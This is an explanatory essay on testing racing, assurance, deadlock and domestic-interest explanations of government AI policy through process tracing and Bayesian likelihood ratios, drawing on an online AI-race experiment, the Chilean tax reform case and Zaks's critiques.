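# Process tracing as a test of racing and assurance explanations in AI policy

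## What racing and assurance models say happens inside a government

Process tracing tests an explanation of a single event, such as a government's decision to build a weapon or ban an export, by looking for evidence about the steps between the supposed cause and the outcome. Political scientists call that chain of beliefs, choices and actions a mechanism. The evidence comes from within the case and includes minutes, memoranda, rejected drafts and the order of events. A statistical study might compare fifty governments and find that those with stronger rivals spend more on arms. A researcher using process tracing would examine one of the fifty to find out whether the people who set its spending were responding to the rival's strength.

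Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, offers two popular explanations for why states compete over artificial intelligence (AI). In the racing model, each state does better by pressing ahead whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. In the assurance model, each state likes mutual restraint best and presses ahead only if it doubts that the other will hold back. Inspections that confirmed a rival's restraint might therefore lead a government in the assurance model to stop racing, whereas a government in the racing model would treat the same finding as a chance to get ahead.

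Readers cannot tell from the word "race" alone which of these a speaker means. The essays in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) share no single definition of a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks). The editors point to another article that counts five separate races between the United States and China.

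### The two games

In both games, two states each choose between racing and holding back, for instance by slowing development or accepting limits on it. The table ranks the four possible outcomes for one state from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). It also ranks them for deadlock and harmony, two situations discussed below.

| Outcome for the state | Racing | Assurance | Deadlock | Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
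| It races alone | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Both hold back | 3 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| It holds back alone | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Game theorists know the racing model as the prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two suspects. Each does better by informing on the other, whatever the other does, so both inform and get longer sentences than if both had kept silent. In the table, racing likewise brings 4 and restraint 3 if the rival holds back, and racing brings 2 and restraint 1 if the rival races. If *p* is the probability that the rival holds back, the expected payoff is 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 2*p* from racing and 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p* from restraint. Racing is better by 1 for every value of *p*, so a state's beliefs about its rival don't affect its decision. Both states race and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back.

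Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, divides the pull to race into an offensive part, the hope of getting ahead of a rival who holds back, and a defensive part, the fear of falling behind a rival who does not. Most formal work on AI has adopted this account. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) is an early example. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, place it among models in which the advantage of arriving first makes unsafe development attractive to each developer, even though it raises the probability of harm.

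The assurance model is also called the stag hunt, after a parable of Rousseau's. Hunters who cooperate catch a stag, but if one leaves to chase a rabbit, he gets a smaller meal and the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers stag, yet one who suspects that the others will chase rabbits does better to chase one too. The best choice in this model therefore depends on *p*. Restraint has an expected payoff of 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p*, and racing has an expected payoff of 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*, so restraint is the better choice if *p* is greater than one half.

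The figure of one half depends on these particular payoffs. In general, the state compares what it would lose by holding back alone instead of racing alongside the rival (here 2 − 1) with what it would gain from mutual restraint over racing alone (here 4 − 3). Restraint is the better choice when *p* exceeds the loss divided by the sum of the loss and the gain. Suppose holding back alone were worth −7 instead of 1. The state's order of preference would be the same, but the loss would be 9 and the gain still 1, so it would have to be more than 90 per cent sure that the rival would hold back before doing so itself. A government can therefore prefer mutual restraint to every other outcome, think the rival will probably hold back, and still race. Jervis makes the same point with a starving hunter, who will probably chase the rabbit even if he likes venison and has a high level of trust in his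 companions.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) concludes with the assurance ranking for AGI, from best to worst: neither side races, racing alone, both racing, holding back alone. It argues that cooperation reduces both the dangers of advanced AI and the danger that an opponent wins a decisive advantage, so leading nations would favour it if they came to understand the risks. This supports a claim about what governments ought to prefer once they understand the risks, but what any government actually prefers is a separate, factual question.

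Jervis gives several reasons why states that want restraint might doubt each other. A hunter might suspect that another misunderstands the situation, lacks self-control, or fears that a third is unreliable, and voicing any of these suspicions makes it more likely to come true. Governments also cannot bind their successors. They face what Jervis calls the security dilemma, in which many of the means by which a state makes itself safer make others less safe. Before the First World War, the British Foreign Secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told the King that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, while no British naval victory could bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis considers this position half correct, because the British overlooked that their own fleet threatened German colonies and trade, whatever Britain intended.

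Andrew Kydd, who turned this reasoning into formal models, defines trust as a belief that the other side is willing to reciprocate cooperation, and mistrust as a belief that it would rather exploit that cooperation (quoted in *Does Cooperation at the International Level Require Trust?*, E-International Relations). Trust here concerns the rival's preferences, whereas *p* concerns its behaviour. A trustworthy rival may still race, because it has doubts of its own. According to *Qualitative Investigation of Theoretical Models* (Lorentzen, Fravel and Paine, 2016), Kydd's formal model implies that spirals of unjustified mistrust, in which two states that both seek only security take each other for aggressors, should be quite rare. Anyone who uses the assurance model to explain a long rivalry as a misunderstanding is therefore claiming that something rare has happened, and needs evidence for it.

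### What a visible race leaves open

Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, adds two situations that game theorists tend to neglect because they pose no puzzle. In deadlock, at least one state prefers competition to mutual restraint, so the states have no common interest and conflict follows. In harmony, each state would show restraint no matter what the other did, so agreements are unnecessary. Oye's example of harmony is a pure economic liberal, who thinks open trade is best even when other countries close their markets.

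Deadlock does not require hostility. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is a long, ambiguous period before AGI arrives, and that a faster, more transparent race might steady relations between states. An official who agreed with her could well prefer a mutual race to mutual restraint without wishing the rival harm.

A fifth possibility, the domestic-interest explanation, is that firms that wanted contracts, agencies that wanted budgets or politicians who wanted votes drove the decision and used foreign rivalry to justify it. Jervis allows for such pressures in a different way. He writes that states content with the status quo will find it especially hard to cooperate if a military-industrial complex makes arms attractive in themselves. One could represent this in the table by adding 3 points to both outcomes in which the state races. The assurance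 column then reads 6, 4, 5, 1, which is the deadlock order. In Jervis's version, officials still watch the rival and weigh four outcomes, but domestic pressures make racing more attractive, whereas in the domestic-interest explanation the policy would have been much the same even if the rival had done nothing.

Both states race in four of the five models. They race in the racing model and in deadlock, in the assurance model if each puts *p* below one half, and in the domestic-interests model if those interests are strong enough in both capitals. They do not race in harmony. Budgets, chip orders and speeches about leadership would look alike to an outsider in all four cases, so even a long record of competition is not by itself evidence for one of these four explanations over another.

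The racing, assurance and deadlock columns differ only in where mutual restraint ranks, which is first in assurance, second in racing and third in deadlock. In all three, racing alone ranks above racing together, and racing together ranks above holding back alone. An unusual document shows how a government's analysis can omit mutual restraint. In March 1903 W. G. Nicholson, writing for Britain's Committee of Imperial Defence, set out what would follow if Britain, Russia or both built railways to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. If Britain alone built, it would gain a considerable defensive advantage. If Russia alone built, Britain would be much worse off. If both built, Britain would have spent a good deal of money and be no better off than before. Nicholson concluded in favour of building. Jervis, who reprints the memorandum, notes that it never mentions the possibility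 that neither side might build, and that this omission strongly biased the analysis.

Nicholson's claim that two railways would leave Britain where it stood, minus the money spent, implies that no railways would have been better than two. On its face, that counts against deadlock. But he never compared having no railways with having the only one, and without that comparison we can't tell whether the racing model or the assurance model fits Britain as he described it.

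In such cases, Oye advises an analyst who observes conflict to suspect deadlock first, and one who observes cooperation to suspect harmony first. The advice comes from medical training, where students learn to think of horses before zebras when they hear hoofbeats. The choice of remedy also depends on this diagnosis. *Arms Races and Cooperation*, by Downs, Rocke and Siverson in the same collection, examines unilateral action, tacit bargaining and negotiation as ways of calming an arms race, and treats races with different underlying preferences separately.

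### Whether the models claim anything about deliberation

A defender of the models may reply that this reads them too literally. The economist Milton Friedman argued that we should judge a theory only by its predictions, because its assumptions were never meant to be accurate descriptions. On that view, a game model treats a state *as if* it compared four payoffs, even if no official did so, and archival evidence of confusion, turf wars and fatigue does not count against the model. Modellers readily concede that their assumptions are descriptively inaccurate. Kydd, in *International Relations Theory*, calls the assumption that states are rational "clearly false, as a descriptive matter", though perhaps close enough in certain contexts.

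Lorentzen and colleagues answer that Friedman's rule does not help choose between models that explain the same facts. AI competition presents this problem. If the racing model predicts only that states compete, the assurance model and deadlock predict it equally well, so observing competition does not favor the racing model over either. Its defender can keep the "as if" reading, but then has to give up the advice that usually comes with the model, because advice about inspection, reassurance or staying ahead depends on which of the three is true.

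They also argue that a model is a claim about how one thing leads to another. It specifies who chooses, in what order, with what information and with what aims, and process tracing looks for evidence on the same points. One of their examples shows why a correct prediction may not be enough. In a well-known model of regime change, high inequality brings democracies down because the rich want to escape redistribution. Haggard and Kaufman went through the cases and found seven unequal countries where democracy had collapsed, but in only two was there evidence that elites had ended it to prevent redistribution. Inequality and collapse could still be correlated, but the finding would cast doubt on the model's explanation of why.

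Requiring every assumption to fit the facts would be too strict, since all models simplify. Lorentzen and colleagues propose that a good criticism replaces an assumption with one that matches the case more closely and significantly changes the conclusion. Game models of AI policy can be criticized for treating the United States as a single person with a single mind, but correcting that assumption changes little on its own. A finding that officials ranked mutual restraint first rather than second would meet this standard, because reassurance could end the race under the first ranking but not under the second.

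The role of beliefs further strengthens the case for looking inside governments. Plous (1987), in *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, suggested that the nuclear arms race might fit a "Perceptual Dilemma" better than the prisoner's dilemma, with the trouble coming from differing perceptions of what each outcome was worth. Jervis likewise argues that decision makers act on the vulnerability they feel. Between the wars, Britain and France faced the same Germany but drew different conclusions about how dangerous it was, a difference that counting ships or divisions would not reveal.

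The objection is still partly right. Lorentzen and colleagues warn that speech is also a strategic choice, and they agree with critics that an explicit admission should not be treated as necessary evidence. Leaders may have reasons to keep quiet about their motives, or may not be introspective enough to write them down. If a memorandum doesn't mention a motive, that is therefore only weak evidence that the motive was absent, and it is weaker still while the files remain secret.

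### An AI race in the laboratory

Experiments offer a different sort of evidence, because the researcher sets the payoffs and observes every choice. Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished, and matched them in pairs. Each player took the role of a company competing for "technological supremacy". In every round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps. A round paid each player 1 unit if both chose Safe and 2 units if both chose Unsafe. If their choices differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 units and the Safe player 0.6. The game ran for at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of stopping after each further round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

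Only players who won or tied risked a setback, which would wipe out everything they had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds played Unsafe times a fixed maximum, which was 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

In each round this is deadlock, as the paper notes, because two Unsafe players earn more than two Safe ones. Over the whole race, the risk of a setback changes this comparison. The paper's formulas give the following expected totals for players who make the same choice in every round.

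| Maximum risk | Unsafe against Safe | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Safe against Unsafe | Resulting game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 109.4 | 59 | 61.2 | 5.4 | Deadlock |
| 60% | 48.6 | 59 | 27.2 | 5.4 | Assurance |
| 90% | 12.2 | 59 | 6.8 | 5.4 | Assurance |

The game fits the racing model only when the maximum risk is between about 13 and 51 per cent, and no group in the experiment played in that range. With the same prize, rules and rival, raising the expected danger changes the game from deadlock to racing, and then to assurance. Two officials who disagree about how risky AI is may therefore be playing different games against the same rival.

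From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time in the 10 per cent risk group and 56 per cent of the time in both the 60 and 90 per cent groups. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted before collecting data that the two riskier groups would differ, and that a player's general appetite for risk would matter. The data supported neither prediction. For a player choosing once and for all between Safe and Unsafe, the totals above make Safe the better plan at 60 per cent risk only if the opponent is at least 68 per cent likely to play Safe. At 90 per cent risk, a 3 per cent likelihood is enough. Players who reasoned as the assurance model assumes should therefore have chosen Safe much more often in the 90 per cent group than in the 60 per cent group, but they chose it equally often in both.

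The finding in the paper's title comes from analyses that the two researchers devised after those null results. The firmest evidence is for imitation. Among players who had just played Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the opponent had just played Unsafe. The evidence on falling behind is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, being behind went with more Unsafe play, but this result is borderline, with *p* (a measure of how easily chance could produce such a result) at 0.048 if the analysis accounts for first-round choices and 0.113 if it does not. After a player's own Unsafe move, being behind went with less Unsafe play. In a simpler analysis without these interactions, being ahead went with slightly more Unsafe play, though not at the conventional level of significance. These results do not establish that falling behind drives unsafe development.

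For states, the experiment is suggestive at best. The players were individuals with a few pounds at stake. They saw every move their opponent made, which intelligence services cannot guarantee, and they could not negotiate, carry out inspections or sign agreements. They had no contractors or voters. Only the winner bore the risk, whereas an accident with advanced AI might harm everyone. The study does support the claim that people in a race respond to what the other side has just done, and governments are staffed by people. But it doesn't show why they respond. Someone who copies an Unsafe move may be afraid or annoyed, or may have concluded that the other player will never cooperate. Fernández Domingos and Han asked the players afterwards to explain their choices and what they had expected of their competitor, but the analysis omits those written answers. The fear in "fear of falling behind"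 is therefore an interpretation of the choices. Process tracers search archives for answers of that kind.

### The test sheet

The differences between the models come down to five questions that one can put to the record of any decision.

1. Did the rival's progress precede the decision and figure in it?
2. Did officials see a safety cost and accept it for fear of falling behind?
3. Did they try to learn whether the rival would hold back, and would a yes have changed the choice?
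4. Did anyone consider mutual restraint, and why did they drop it?
5. Did policy follow domestic beneficiaries more closely than the rival's moves?

| Question | Racing | Assurance | Deadlock | Domestic interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Rival's progress | Figures early, as fact or expectation | Figures early, as fact or expectation | May figure, but need not | Turns up late, in the public case |
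| 2. Safety cost accepted from fear | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 3. A yes would change the choice | No | Yes | No | No |
| 4. Mutual restraint | Wanted, but nobody could enforce it | Wanted most, but trust was lacking | Judged worse than competing | Ignored, or blocked by those who would lose |
| 5. Policy follows beneficiaries | No | No | No | Yes |

Question 1 is the easiest to answer and the least informative. It is mainly what methodologists call a hoop test, which an explanation must pass to remain plausible, though passing proves little. If officials settled on the policy before the rival's progress appeared in their papers, both racing and assurance become doubtful. But under either model, a government may act on progress it only anticipates.

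Question 2 separates racing and assurance from the other two. In the racing and assurance models, officials would rather that neither side raced, so they should see drawbacks in racing and say that they accept them because of the rival. In deadlock, officials either see no such drawbacks or would accept them whatever the rival did.

Question 3 separates racing from assurance mainly through its second half, because curiosity about the rival is compatible with both. Jervis notes that a prisoner's dilemma that repeats indefinitely comes to resemble a stag hunt, since each side would give up its power to defect if the other did the same. A government in the racing model that expects decades of rivalry may therefore sound out its rival, pay for good intelligence and even sign an enforceable treaty. The evidence that distinguishes the models is what officials planned to do if they learned that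 the rival would hold back whatever their own government did. Officials in the assurance model would stop, while those in the racing model would see a chance to get ahead.

Silence on question 3 is harder to interpret. A government that wants restraint but is certain its rival will race has no reason to ask. It may also not realize there is a question to ask. In 1949 Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed with a senator that only a nation planning aggression had cause to fear the North Atlantic Treaty. Jervis argues that officials who think this way will take the rival's objections as proof of bad intent. In such cases, the documents would look nearly the same under either model. Lorentzen and colleagues recommend picking cases in which competing explanations predict different things. For racing and assurance, that means decisions in which at least one person in the government thought the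 other side might stop.

Question 4 tests for deadlock and supplies the comparison that Nicholson left out. A government's reason for dropping restraint is more informative than the fact that it did so. If officials say the other side would cheat, that points to assurance or racing, but if they say their country would be worse off even if the other side kept its word, that points to deadlock. When governments do agree to hold back, the same question can be used to rule out harmony, in which each would have held back alone and the agreement changed nothing.

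Answering question 5 requires a comparison over time. If the policy tightens and loosens as the rival advances and stalls, the rival's progress is probably part of the cause. If the policy shifts when a company gains influence with the president while the rival does nothing new, domestic interest seems the better explanation. But competing explanations are only sometimes mutually exclusive, a point of Zaks's that Collier (2011) takes up in a 2019 addendum to his article on process tracing. Fear of a rival may put a policy on the agenda, and a lobby may then decide its terms. In that case, a yes to question 5 does not rule out a yes to question 1, and the researcher has to say which part of the decision each factor explains.

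## How the tests weigh evidence, from hoop tests to Bayes' rule

Two researchers can agree on every answer to those five questions and still disagree about what caused a decision if they give the same document different weight. Some process tracers decide how much weight to give evidence by sorting it into four tests. Others estimate probabilities and combine them with Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief given new evidence.

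### The four tests

The tests come from the political scientist Stephen Van Evera. They differ in whether passing is necessary for an explanation to be true, sufficient to establish it, both, or neither. Suppose a government has sped up its AI programme, and a researcher wants to know whether the racing model explains this better than domestic interests do.

Looking for a threat assessment among the decision papers would be a hoop test of the racing explanation, meaning that passing is necessary but not sufficient to confirm it. Officials who feared the rival would almost certainly have asked what it was doing, so the absence of an assessment would count heavily against the explanation. Finding one would prove little, because an agency that only wanted money would probably have commissioned one too.

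A private memo in which an official accepts a known safety risk to stay ahead would pass a smoking-gun test, which is sufficient but not necessary to confirm the racing explanation. An official would be unlikely to write such a memo if fear of the rival played no part. But most frightened officials never put such reasoning on paper, so racing could easily be the right explanation even if no memo exists.

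Passing a doubly decisive test is both necessary and sufficient for accepting an explanation. A full transcript of the meeting at which the head of government decided, with everyone speaking freely, might come close to providing such a test. Passing a straw-in-the-wind test is neither necessary nor sufficient. For example, a government that fears its rival is slightly more likely to give a speech calling AI a race, but governments have many reasons to give such speeches.

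"Necessary" and "sufficient" are too strong for historical evidence. A frightened government might take its briefings orally, and an official might write an alarming memo to impress a superior. Probabilities leave room for these exceptions. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence under one explanation divided by its probability under a rival. A ratio above 1 favours the first explanation, one below 1 favours the rival, and a ratio of 1 favours neither. The probabilities in the table are invented for illustration.

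| Test | Passing is | Probability under racing | Probability under domestic interest | Ratio if found | Ratio if shown to be absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | Neither | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| Hoop | Necessary | 0.95 | 0.60 | 1.58 | 0.125 |
| Smoking gun | Sufficient | 0.20 | 0.02 | 10 | 0.82 |
| Doubly decisive | Both | 0.95 | 0.02 | 47.5 | 0.05 |

Every test therefore has two places on the scale, one for finding the evidence and one for showing that it never existed. The straw in the wind and the hoop test have nearly the same effect when the evidence is found, but when it is missing, the first cuts the odds on racing by a third and the second by seven-eighths. No sharp line separates one type of test from the next. If the memo's probability under racing rose gradually from 0.20 to 0.95, the smoking gun test would gradually become doubly decisive.

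For this reason Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, drop the test names. They argue that confirmation is always a matter of degree. They point to a published illustration of a smoking gun in which the evidence has a probability of 0.20 if the explanation is true and 0.05 if the rival is true. That ratio of 4 would move a researcher from even odds to 80 per cent confidence in the explanation, leaving a 20 per cent chance that the rival is true.

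The test names are still useful when a researcher is deciding which files to request, but they are misleading if taken to mean that a document has a fixed weight as evidence. Fairfield and Charman give the example of a suspect's glove found at a murder scene. The glove is strong evidence if the only other suspect is a stranger, but much weaker if the other suspect is a bitter ex-spouse who could have planted it.

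### Bayes' rule and the decibel scale

Let R stand for racing, D for the domestic-interest explanation and E for a piece of evidence. In its odds form, Bayes' rule is:

P(R | E) / P(D | E) = [P(R) / P(D)] × [P(E | R) / P(E | D)]

The upright bar means "given". The left side is the odds on racing after the researcher has taken the evidence into account. It equals the prior odds, which are the odds before the evidence, multiplied by the likelihood ratio. To estimate P(E | R), the researcher supposes that racing is true and judges how surprising the document would then be. The researcher does the same for D to estimate P(E | D), the other half of the ratio.

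Fairfield and Charman advise treating the fact that a person said something as the evidence, not the content of the statement. Suppose an official tells an interviewer that a rival's progress forced the government's hand. The researcher should ask how likely this official would be to say so if it were true, and how likely if it were false. Someone who has to defend the policy in public might be about as likely to say it either way, in which case the ratio of the two likelihoods is close to 1.

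Likelihood ratios multiply, which makes long calculations hard to follow. Fairfield and Charman therefore convert them to decibels, which a researcher can add, by taking ten times the base-10 logarithm of each ratio. A ratio of 10 becomes 10 decibels, and a ratio of 100 becomes 20. They chose the unit because people perceive loudness, like many other sensations, in proportions rather than equal steps. One decibel, roughly the move from even odds to 5 to 4, is about the smallest change in belief that a person can reliably quantify. They suggest 30 decibels, a ratio of 1,000, for evidence that strongly favours one explanation over another.

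Researchers can start with equal prior odds, choose odds that reflect what is already known, or repeat the calculation with several different prior odds. They can also report only the likelihood ratios and let readers supply their own priors.

### A threat assessment and a memo

If a researcher starts from even odds and finds both documents from the hoop and smoking-gun rows of the table, the odds on racing become 1.58 × 10, or about 15.8 to 1. This assumes for now that the two documents are independent of each other.

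| Threat assessment | Memo | Odds on racing | Probability of racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found | Found | 15.8 to 1 | 94% |
| Found | Shown to be absent | 1.29 to 1 | 56% |
| Shown to be absent | Found | 1.25 to 1 | 56% |
| Shown to be absent | Shown to be absent | 0.10 to 1 | 9% |

The third row shows how the two approaches differ. On a strict reading of the four tests, racing is ruled out because it failed a hoop test, but it also passed a test that is sufficient to establish it. The calculation avoids this contradiction, since the two findings nearly cancel and leave the researcher's confidence in racing close to where it started.

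Even the best result in the table, 12 decibels from the two documents together, is well short of 30. A reader who first thought the domestic-interest explanation ten times as likely as racing would end up giving racing a probability of only 61 per cent.

The 94 per cent also depends on racing and domestic interest being the only explanations considered. Officials in the assurance model, who would hold back if they trusted the rival to do so, also fear falling behind. Suppose each document is as likely under assurance as under racing, and all three explanations start out equally probable. After both documents are found, the probabilities are 48 per cent for racing, 48 per cent for assurance and 3 per cent for domestic interest. The researcher has learned a good deal about whether rivalry mattered, but still has no evidence on whether reassurance could have ended it.

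The two documents also don't show that one step in the chain caused the next. A threat assessment shows that officials had information about the rival, but they may have filed it and done what they had already planned. *Process Tracing and the Problem of Evaluating Causal Relationships Within a Case* (2026) addresses how evidence from within a case can support a particular causal link in a proposed mechanism.

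### When one document depends on another

Multiplying 1.58 by 10 is valid only if, under each explanation, the assessment's existence makes the memo neither more nor less likely. The general rule is to judge how likely each new piece of evidence is, given the explanation and all the evidence already counted.

Suppose the memo quotes the assessment and could not have existed without it. Finding both is then no stronger evidence than finding the memo alone. The probability of finding both is 0.20 under racing and 0.02 under domestic interest, so the odds are 10 to 1 in favour of racing, and its probability is 91 per cent instead of 94.

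Dependence between documents can also make the evidence stronger. An agency writing for show might produce a polished assessment and make sure that nobody wrote anything candid. If the assessment halved the memo's probability under domestic interest, from 0.02 to 0.01, but left it at 0.20 under racing, the probability of racing given both documents would be 97 per cent.

These differences are small with two documents but grow quickly with more. Ten independent threat assessments, each with a ratio of 1.58, would together raise the probability of the racing explanation from 50 to 99 per cent. If nine of them copied the first, the probability should rise only to 61 per cent. A historian who finds the same warning in the files of ten agencies therefore needs to know where each agency got it.

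Evidence from different kinds of sources can still be dependent. In an example from Fairfield and Charman, an informant tells a story in a December interview, and the researcher later finds the same story in a newspaper from May. The informant may have read it there. Fairfield and Charman add that two pieces of evidence can be independent under one explanation but not under another, and admit that nobody can track all of these connections in a real case.

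### The Chilean tax reform

Fairfield and Charman applied the method to a case from Fairfield's own research and reported all the numbers. In 2005 Chile abolished a tax subsidy for shareholders in the richest 0.5 per cent of the population. The right-wing opposition had a majority in the senate and had long defended the subsidy. During that year's presidential campaign, the opposition's candidate, Joaquín Lavín, blamed the government for inequality. President Ricardo Lagos responded by challenging the opposition to help abolish the subsidy within 24 hours, and it did.

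Fairfield's explanation was that Lagos's "equity appeal" meant the right would lose too many votes by resisting. Fairfield and Charman compared this explanation with three rivals. Stable institutions might have encouraged consensus between the parties. The right's core supporters might have had less to lose, since a 1998 law had closed the subsidy to newcomers. Or the right might have followed the median voter, as parties do in a standard model of elections. The table gives the weight of each piece of evidence, in decibels, for the equity appeal over each rival.

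| Evidence | Against institutions | Against core supporters | Against median voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier attempts at abolition had failed because the right resisted | 30 | 3 | 30 |
| Lagos and a finance official credited the appeal | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Talks with business after 2001 had failed | 26 | 30 | 26 |
| An adviser to the right said its legislators feared losing votes | 30 | 30 | 0 |
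| A right-leaning newspaper reported that Lavín's advisers saw a trap | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| A deputy on the right said the party gave way to protect its candidate | 30 | 30 | 29 |
| Total | 156 | 133 | 115 |

The exercise changed how Fairfield read the evidence. An earlier appendix, which used the named tests, had treated statements by Lagos's side as strong support. In the exercise they are the weakest evidence overall, because a government would like to take credit whatever had happened. The failed attempts at abolition had looked like weak support, but they are strong evidence against the institutional explanation because the institutions had been the same on every earlier occasion. Admissions by the right carry a lot of weight because they were embarrassing. A researcher could get most of this benefit without numbers by asking how surprising each document would be under each named rival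 explanation.

The totals are less convincing. A weight of 115 decibels means that interviews, congressional records and newspaper articles yield odds of more than 300 billion to one. If there is even one chance in a thousand that the true explanation is not among the four, that doubt outweighs everything in the table. An obvious candidate is that the appeal worked in 2005 because the right's supporters had less left to defend. Fairfield and Charman mention it but exclude it by assumption to keep the analysis manageable.

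They also checked their work by taking the evidence in a different order, which should not change the result. On the first attempt, the probabilities for some explanations differed by several orders of magnitude. They then adjusted the numbers in both versions until the two agreed. For most pieces of evidence they kept the likelihood ratios the same in both orders, which largely guaranteed the final agreement. For example, the deputy's admission has a probability of 1 per cent under the equity appeal when it comes first and 5 per cent when it comes after the newspaper's report. They raised its probability under the rival explanations by the same factor of five, while noting that there was no reason for the factors to be equal.

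The sensitivity analysis is better support for their conclusion. Even after they cut most of the likelihood ratios by a factor of 50, a reader would have needed prior odds of about 10,000 to 1 against the equity appeal to end up undecided between it and the median-voter explanation. So the ranking of the four explanations looks robust, though their probabilities do not. The whole analysis took more pages than Fairfield's original article, which also covered three other cases.

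### Starting from many cases

Macartan Humphreys and Alan Jacobs, in *Mixing Methods* (2015), designed a model that combines evidence from within cases with correlations across them. As Fairfield and Charman summarize it, the model sorts cases into four types by how a cause would affect them. If the cause is a capable rival and the outcome is racing, an "adverse" country races only if it has no such rival, a "beneficial" one races only if it has one, a "chronic" one never races, and a "destined" one races either way. The labels come from medicine and don't imply approval.

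A country that has a capable rival and races is either beneficial, meaning it races because of the rival, or destined, meaning it would race anyway. The racing and assurance models imply the first type, and the domestic-interest explanation implies the second. Researchers can't observe a country's type directly, but they can estimate how common each type is by comparing countries. Suppose 60 per cent of countries with capable rivals race and 10 per cent of those without them do. If no country is adverse and rivals are distributed as if at random, then 10 per cent of countries are destined and 50 per cent are beneficial. The odds that rivalry caused the race are therefore 5 to 1 before the researcher examines any files. The memo has a ratio of 10, so finding it would raise the odds to 50 to 1. Researchers can also use what they find in the files of several countries to revise the estimated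 shares.

Fairfield and Charman find this cumbersome for explaining a single event, because the hidden types contain no information about mechanisms. They prefer to ask directly how likely each document is under each explanation. A more basic problem for AI policy is that only a few states can race at the frontier and nothing about their rivalries resembles random assignment, so the shares would be guesses.

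To use these types, a researcher must say exactly what the proposed cause is. Suppose it is the rival's decision to race instead of holding back. A state in the racing model is then destined, because it would have raced whatever the rival chose. Only a state in the assurance model is beneficial, because it would have raced only if the rival did. "China made us do it" could mean that China is a capable rival or that China refused to stop. A Chinese halt would have changed American policy only under the second meaning.

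### Zaks's criticisms

In *Updating Bayesian(s)*, the political scientist Sherry Zaks (2020) examined several claims made by supporters of the Bayesian approach, including that the order of the evidence is irrelevant and that the method guards against confirmation bias. Zaks concluded that in many respects the method, as it stood, introduced more bias than it corrected. Bennett, Charman and Fairfield (2021) defended the method in *Understanding Bayesianism*, and Zaks (2022) responded in *Return to the Scene of the Crime* by trying to use it.

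Bayesian process tracers compare explanations that exclude one another, but Zaks argues that competing explanations can both be true. For example, greed and grievance may both drive a rebellion. Bennett and colleagues answer that explanations can exclude one another even when they share causes. They rewrite the example as four explanations: the rebellion was driven mainly by greed, mainly by grievance, by each separately, or by greedy leaders exploiting aggrieved followers. Only one of these can be true of a given rebellion. The same method works for an AI policy shaped partly by a rival and partly by a lobby.

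They also show that an alternative rule that Zaks proposed in 2017 for overlapping explanations leads to contradictions. Under that rule, a clue with a probability of 0.5 under each of two theories has a probability of 0.75 if both are true. But if one theory already contains the other, supposing both are true is the same as supposing the larger one is true, so the probability must be 0.5.

The defenders are therefore right about the logic, and Zaks accepts that distinguishing causes from explanations corrects an oversight in earlier work on process tracing. The remaining problem is how a researcher can know that the list of explanations is complete. Zaks counts three methods in the Bayesian literature for combining two causes and finds no rule for choosing among them. There probably cannot be one, since nobody can list in advance every explanation that might be true. A result is always relative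 to the explanations considered, and researchers should say so when they report it.

Zaks also worried that the number of comparisons would grow rapidly as rival explanations were added. With four explanations there are six pairs. Bennett and colleagues reply that three comparisons are enough, because the others follow from them. In the Chilean table, for example, subtracting 115 from 156 gives 41 decibels in favour of the median voter over institutions, without any new judgement about the evidence.

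The dispute about order is harder to settle. Bennett and colleagues say that a researcher who thinks of a new explanation halfway through the files should go back to the beginning, set prior odds as if the evidence were still unknown, and weigh all of it again. This avoids counting anything twice. They add that evidence for one explanation over a second doesn't show how the first compares with a third. This is mathematically correct, but people cannot unread a file. In the Chilean case, two careful researchers who knew that order should not matter still got very different answers from two orders of the evidence. The rule is useful for detecting this bias, but it doesn't prevent it.

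### A murder in Los Angeles

Zaks chose the simplest case available, a murder with two suspects. The victim is found dead in Echo Park, Los Angeles, at 8:15 p.m. An eyewitness saw Adam's car nearby. Credit card receipts place Bertrand at a dim sum restaurant in another part of the region at 7:45. Bertrand had also left a voicemail asking the victim to drop off some papers near the scene by 7:30. The three explanations come from Bennett and colleagues and start out equally probable.

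| Evidence | Adam alone | Bertrand alone | Bertrand lured the victim and Adam killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam's car | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| Bertrand's receipts | 0.14 | 0.005 | 0.14 |
| Bertrand's voicemail | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Resulting probability | 7.7% | 0.1% | 92.2% |

The result is 92 per cent confidence in a conspiracy, although nothing links the two men to each other or either of them to the killing. Zaks concludes that the method lacks safeguards against drawing very certain conclusions from very thin evidence.

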